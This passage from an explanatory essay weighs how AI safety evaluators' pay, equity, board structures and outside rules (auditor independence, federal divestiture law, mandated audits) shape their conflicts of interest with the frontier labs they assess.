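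That risk grows with the salary. On the same assumptions, an evaluator who gets an extra $500,000 a year in place of equity has an expected loss of $20,000. With an extra $1.5 million a year, the expected loss is $45,000, nearly as much as the shares added. Very high cash pay from a company that depends on lab fees therefore recreates much of the conflict. The company could remove most of it by promising six months' severance to any evaluator it lays off.

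The company would also need $15 million a year in cash to pay 30 evaluators an extra $500,000 each. To raise this by selling new shares, a company valued at $40 million would have to sell shares worth more than a third of its value every year, while one valued at $1.25 billion, like Goodfire, would have to sell about 1.2%. The company with four clients could instead raise each lab's fee from $5 million to $8.75 million. Labs could easily afford this, but the company would then depend even more on each contract.

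### Separate research and product arms

Apollo Research has a separate product team, but that team seems to belong to the same company as the research team. If so, the value of an evaluator's shares depends on the work of both.

This can still help if the product sells well. Suppose a company is worth $200 million, with $180 million from monitoring software and $20 million from evaluations for four labs. Losing one evaluation client then reduces the company's value by $5 million, and an evaluator with 0.5% of the shares loses $25,000 instead of $250,000. This assumes that the lab isn't also a large software customer.

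In a stricter version, a nonprofit would employ the evaluators and a company would employ the product engineers. The evaluators would earn cash salaries funded by donors and have no stake in software sales, as long as the company didn't fund the nonprofit. Apollo hasn't decided what its old nonprofit will do, but says the remaining money might go to building the field of evaluations, the science of scheming or governance work.

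### Capped returns

OpenAI capped its investors' and employees' returns until 2025, partly so they would put less weight on profit. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law review article by Weiss, gives an example in which a cap leads an owner to oppose a safety measure.

Two people each own half of a hypothetical startup worth $100 million. A new safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the startup's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million. An ordinary owner would expect to gain $2.5 million from the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million would expect to lose $2.5 million, because they would share in the fall but not the rise. An owner with a $5 million cap would receive the same amount either way, and one with a $500 million cap would have the same expected gain as an ordinary owner.

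An evaluator's shares work the same way. If a harsh report would reduce an evaluator's stake from $1 million to $750,000, a cap of $1 million or more leaves the whole loss in place, and only a cap of $750,000 or less removes it. But shares that can never pay more than $750,000 won't attract someone whose lab offer includes $1.5 million of stock a year. A cap therefore reduces this conflict only by removing the large potential gain that makes options attractive.

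Weiss expects employees with capped shares to prefer uncapped equity elsewhere or to ask for higher salaries. Consistent with this, OpenAI listed attracting and retaining talent among its reasons for the restructuring that removed its caps.

### Directors with a mission mandate

Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board has three seats now, so the sixth will exist only if the board expands.

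Daniel Kokotajlo, the first mission director, was a researcher at OpenAI until 2024. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. This makes him a credible judge of whether money is influencing someone else's work.

Boards normally approve option grants, so a mission director can find out how many shares each evaluator is getting. He could propose paying evaluators in cash or forbidding managers from rewarding anyone for a renewed contract, and he could invite evaluators to bring disputed edits directly to him. But the other two directors can outvote him, and on a board of six with two mission directors, the other four could still outvote them. His strongest move might be to resign and explain why, which would badly hurt the company because its customers pay for its credibility.

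Apollo could give the mission director a veto over evaluators' pay and dismissals. It says it is still working on further governance mechanisms, which may include something like this. Luthien has done less in practice. Its charter allows an outside body to elect a mission director, but the founders have postponed the appointment and set no deadline.

Weiss doubts that outside directors can do much even with formal control. They usually know less about the technology than the founders do, and they give way when the company depends on someone who wants profits. Suppose a product would be worth 5 units to society as it is, and 15 with another safety feature. An investor threatens to stop funding the company unless it releases the product immediately. A director who cares only about society will agree, because 5 units are better than nothing, which is what society would get if the company closed.

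A mission director at an evaluator could face the same choice. If a lab threatened to withhold its next model over one paragraph of a report, the director might reasonably decide that keeping access mattered more. METR's staff have no shares, yet they admitted that similar considerations affected their report on OpenAI. A mission director is more useful for setting evaluators' pay in advance than for arguing with a lab once the company depends on that lab.

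### The cost of an unusual structure

Weiss argues more broadly that unusual structures make it harder to raise money and hire. Investors who can't control when the company sells itself will offer less for its shares. Founders may put in less effort if outsiders can remove them over a debatable safety question. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs from 2013 to 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall.

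The count shows that PBCs are rare, but that may be because few founders wanted to start one. The rest of the argument is mostly theoretical, and Weiss acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic are too small a sample to generalize from. Apollo's investors offered more money than it was raising, despite its mission seat. This is consistent with Weiss's expectation that weaker structures cost less, since one seat out of three takes little control from anyone. A veto over evaluators' pay would be a better test of the argument.

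Weiss also assumes that talented people mainly want valuable equity. Some safety researchers want evidence that an employer is independent, as Benton did when he joined METR. For them, a strong mission director might make up for less valuable shares.

### What donors would have to pay

A nonprofit can pay well without offering equity if donors fund extra cash pay instead. METR already advertises base salaries competitive with the labs', so donors would only need to replace the equity. For 30 researchers, that would cost $15 million a year at $500,000 each, or $45 million at $1.5 million each.

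If each researcher's base salary is $450,000, an extra $500,000 brings their pay to $950,000, just below the threshold for the excise tax on nonprofit pay. An extra $1.5 million brings it to $1.95 million each, and the tax adds about $6 million across the group, for a total of $51 million on top of base salaries.

Donors might not have to match the labs' pay in full. If safety researchers would accept a quarter less than $1.95 million, about the discount Stern found among biologists, each would need about $1 million on top of the base salary. For 30 people, that would cost roughly $33 million a year, including the tax.

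This would affect other organizations too. McAleese's count implies that about 515 people do technical safety work outside the three largest labs. If each expected an extra $500,000 a year, paying it would cost about $258 million annually. Government institutes probably couldn't match that raise even if donors funded it at every nonprofit.

METR would also have to raise its share of the money without lab employees, whose donations it refuses.

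#### Retention awards

A donor could promise each of the 30 researchers $1 million in cash for staying four years. This would cost $30 million, or $7.5 million a year, and less if some left early. Depositing the money in advance would make the promise more believable, because the award wouldn't depend on the nonprofit's fundraising in year four.

Retention awards address a conflict that cash salaries don't. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab might think less about that job if leaving meant losing a $1 million award. The effect ends when the award is paid, and $1 million wouldn't keep someone whose lab offer was much larger. The nonprofit could delay half the award until a year after the person leaves, and cancel that half if they join a lab they evaluated. METR is based in California, though, where courts strike down many agreements that penalize people for joining another employer.

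#### Prizes for past work

In the comments under Carol's essay, Austin compared prizes to advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for something useful if someone makes it. He acknowledged that judging what an organization had achieved would take teams of capable grantmakers.

A funder could reward evaluators for being right by awarding prizes several years after their reports, when a lab's reaction would matter less. The prizes could go to warnings that later events confirmed and to reassuring reports that held up. The funder would have to reward both, or evaluators would learn to exaggerate.

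Prizes are an expensive way to recruit people, because they are as risky as options. Most researchers would value the chance of a prize at much less than it costs the funder on average. Prizes are more useful for giving nonprofit founders some of the wealth that founders of successful companies get.

### What financial auditors may own

Financial auditors have worked for paying clients for much longer than AI evaluators have. The Securities and Exchange Commission (2021), which regulates US stock markets, sets rules for the firms that audit listed companies. Under these rules, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

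The rule prohibits the audit firm, the people closest to the audit, and their spouses and dependents from directly owning even one share of a client. The people closest to the audit include everyone who supervises it, up to the chief executive, and anyone who recommends the lead auditor's pay. They can still own a diversified fund that holds the client's shares. The client can't own any part of the audit firm either, so under this rule Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic, which has invested in it.

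Several other provisions would suit AI evaluators:

- **New clients.** An auditor who owns a prospective client's shares can sell them before the work starts. Someone who inherits shares must sell within 30 days of being able to.
- **Former employees.** People who used to work for a client can't help audit any period when they were there. A researcher who left a lab in August could evaluate a model it trained later, but not the ones it was training in July.
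- **Fees and rotation.** The fee can't depend on the findings, and the lead auditor must leave the client's audit for five years after five years in a row.
- **Other services.** The regulator considers whether a service would put auditors in the position of checking their own work. An evaluator that sold a lab monitoring software and then judged the lab's monitoring would have this problem.

But auditors may own the audit firm. The rule refers repeatedly to the firm's partners and shareholders, whose income comes from the clients they audit. A safety company could fairly point out that a profession with strict rules about owning shares in clients lets its members own shares in their employer.

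The comparison is less favorable for a company with few clients. An audit firm with 500 clients of equal size loses 0.2% of its revenue when one leaves, while the hypothetical evaluator with four clients loses 25%. The rule sets no fixed limit on the share of a firm's revenue that comes from one client, so an AI evaluator could follow it closely and still depend on one lab.

Audit partners also can't earn pay for selling a client anything other than audits and similar reviews. Paying evaluators in safety company shares would comply with the letter of this rule, because every shareholder gains from a software sale, whoever made it. But the shares would still reward an evaluator for keeping a lab happy enough to buy the software. Audit firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed audit clients are exempt, and many AI evaluation organizations are about that small.

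The rule's wide coverage would be the most useful part for a safety company to borrow if it adopted cash-only pay. Paying the testing team in cash does little to limit the conflict of interest if a founder with 20% of the shares edits their reports and sets their salaries. The company could let the founder keep the shares and give final control over reports to someone who owns none.

### What federal officials must sell

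Federal officials face a stricter rule. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), it is a crime for them to take part personally and substantially in a government matter that affects their own finances or those of certain people connected to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* groups the wider rules under disqualification, disclosure and divestiture (selling the asset).

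The law also covers the finances of an official's spouse and minor children, and of any employer the official is negotiating a job with. Bak-Coleman's invented lab founder would have to step aside once he began discussing the job his sister offered him. His sister's shares alone wouldn't disqualify him under this law.

Selling shares can lead to a large tax bill. Suppose a researcher joins a government testing team with $5 million of lab shares that cost almost nothing. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on selling them would be about $1.2 million. Federal officials can defer the tax by obtaining a certificate of divestiture, under rules set out in the Office of Government Ethics' *Title 5*, and putting the proceeds into government bonds or approved diversified funds within 60 days. They then owe the tax only when they sell those investments.

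A researcher who sold the same shares to join METR or Apollo would owe the tax immediately. If Congress wanted more lab researchers to become evaluators, it could extend the certificates to approved outside organizations. The researcher could then sell lab equity without immediately losing nearly a quarter of its value to tax, which the government would usually collect later.

Small organizations can adopt a simpler rule. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, prohibits staff from owning individual shares in companies they cover, betting on those shares, or owning AI-related funds, but allows broad index funds. A reporter married to a lab employee can't directly cover that lab, but can write about its competitors if Transformer discloses the marriage. METR leaves itself more room to decide each case. It promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose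 the rest in its company assessments.

### Proposals for independent AI audits

AEF-1, the voluntary standard that METR helped write, deals with evaluators' finances mostly through disclosure. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes independent audits of frontier labs but doesn't carry them out, so it has no audit clients to please.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the proposal, which Gyges quotes, Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The quoted proposal covers what evaluators would see and check, but not who would pay them or what shares they could own.

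Bank supervisors have legal protections that METR's staff lack. The United States Code's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) applies the federal conflict-of-interest law to employees of the Federal Reserve banks, which supervise many US banks. A bank can't send these supervisors away, whereas Gyges argues that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

METR's Chris Painter has suggested that regulation could draw more lab researchers into jobs without equity, and one bill before Congress would require outside audits. Potential recruits include the more than 1,300 frontier lab employees who, according to 金融界, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing too fast for humans to control. If 2% of them became evaluators at METR, its technical staff would nearly double.

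Mandatory audits would also give labs a reason to help pay for more evaluators, because a shortage could delay their products. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $68 million a year at its third-quarter rate. That is more than the $51 million needed to give 30 nonprofit researchers $1.5 million each in place of equity.

If each lab could choose and pay its own auditor, a legal requirement for audits might create a market for lenient reports. A regulator could instead collect the levy and assign the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Apollo Research seems open to such a change, since it says it will generally charge the organizations it works for until the field is developed enough that other arrangements may be promising.

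Evaluators could then own shares in their employer and have much less reason to please a lab, because the lab couldn't switch to another evaluation company. They would still have to sell any lab shares, and their company might try to please the regulator that assigned the work.
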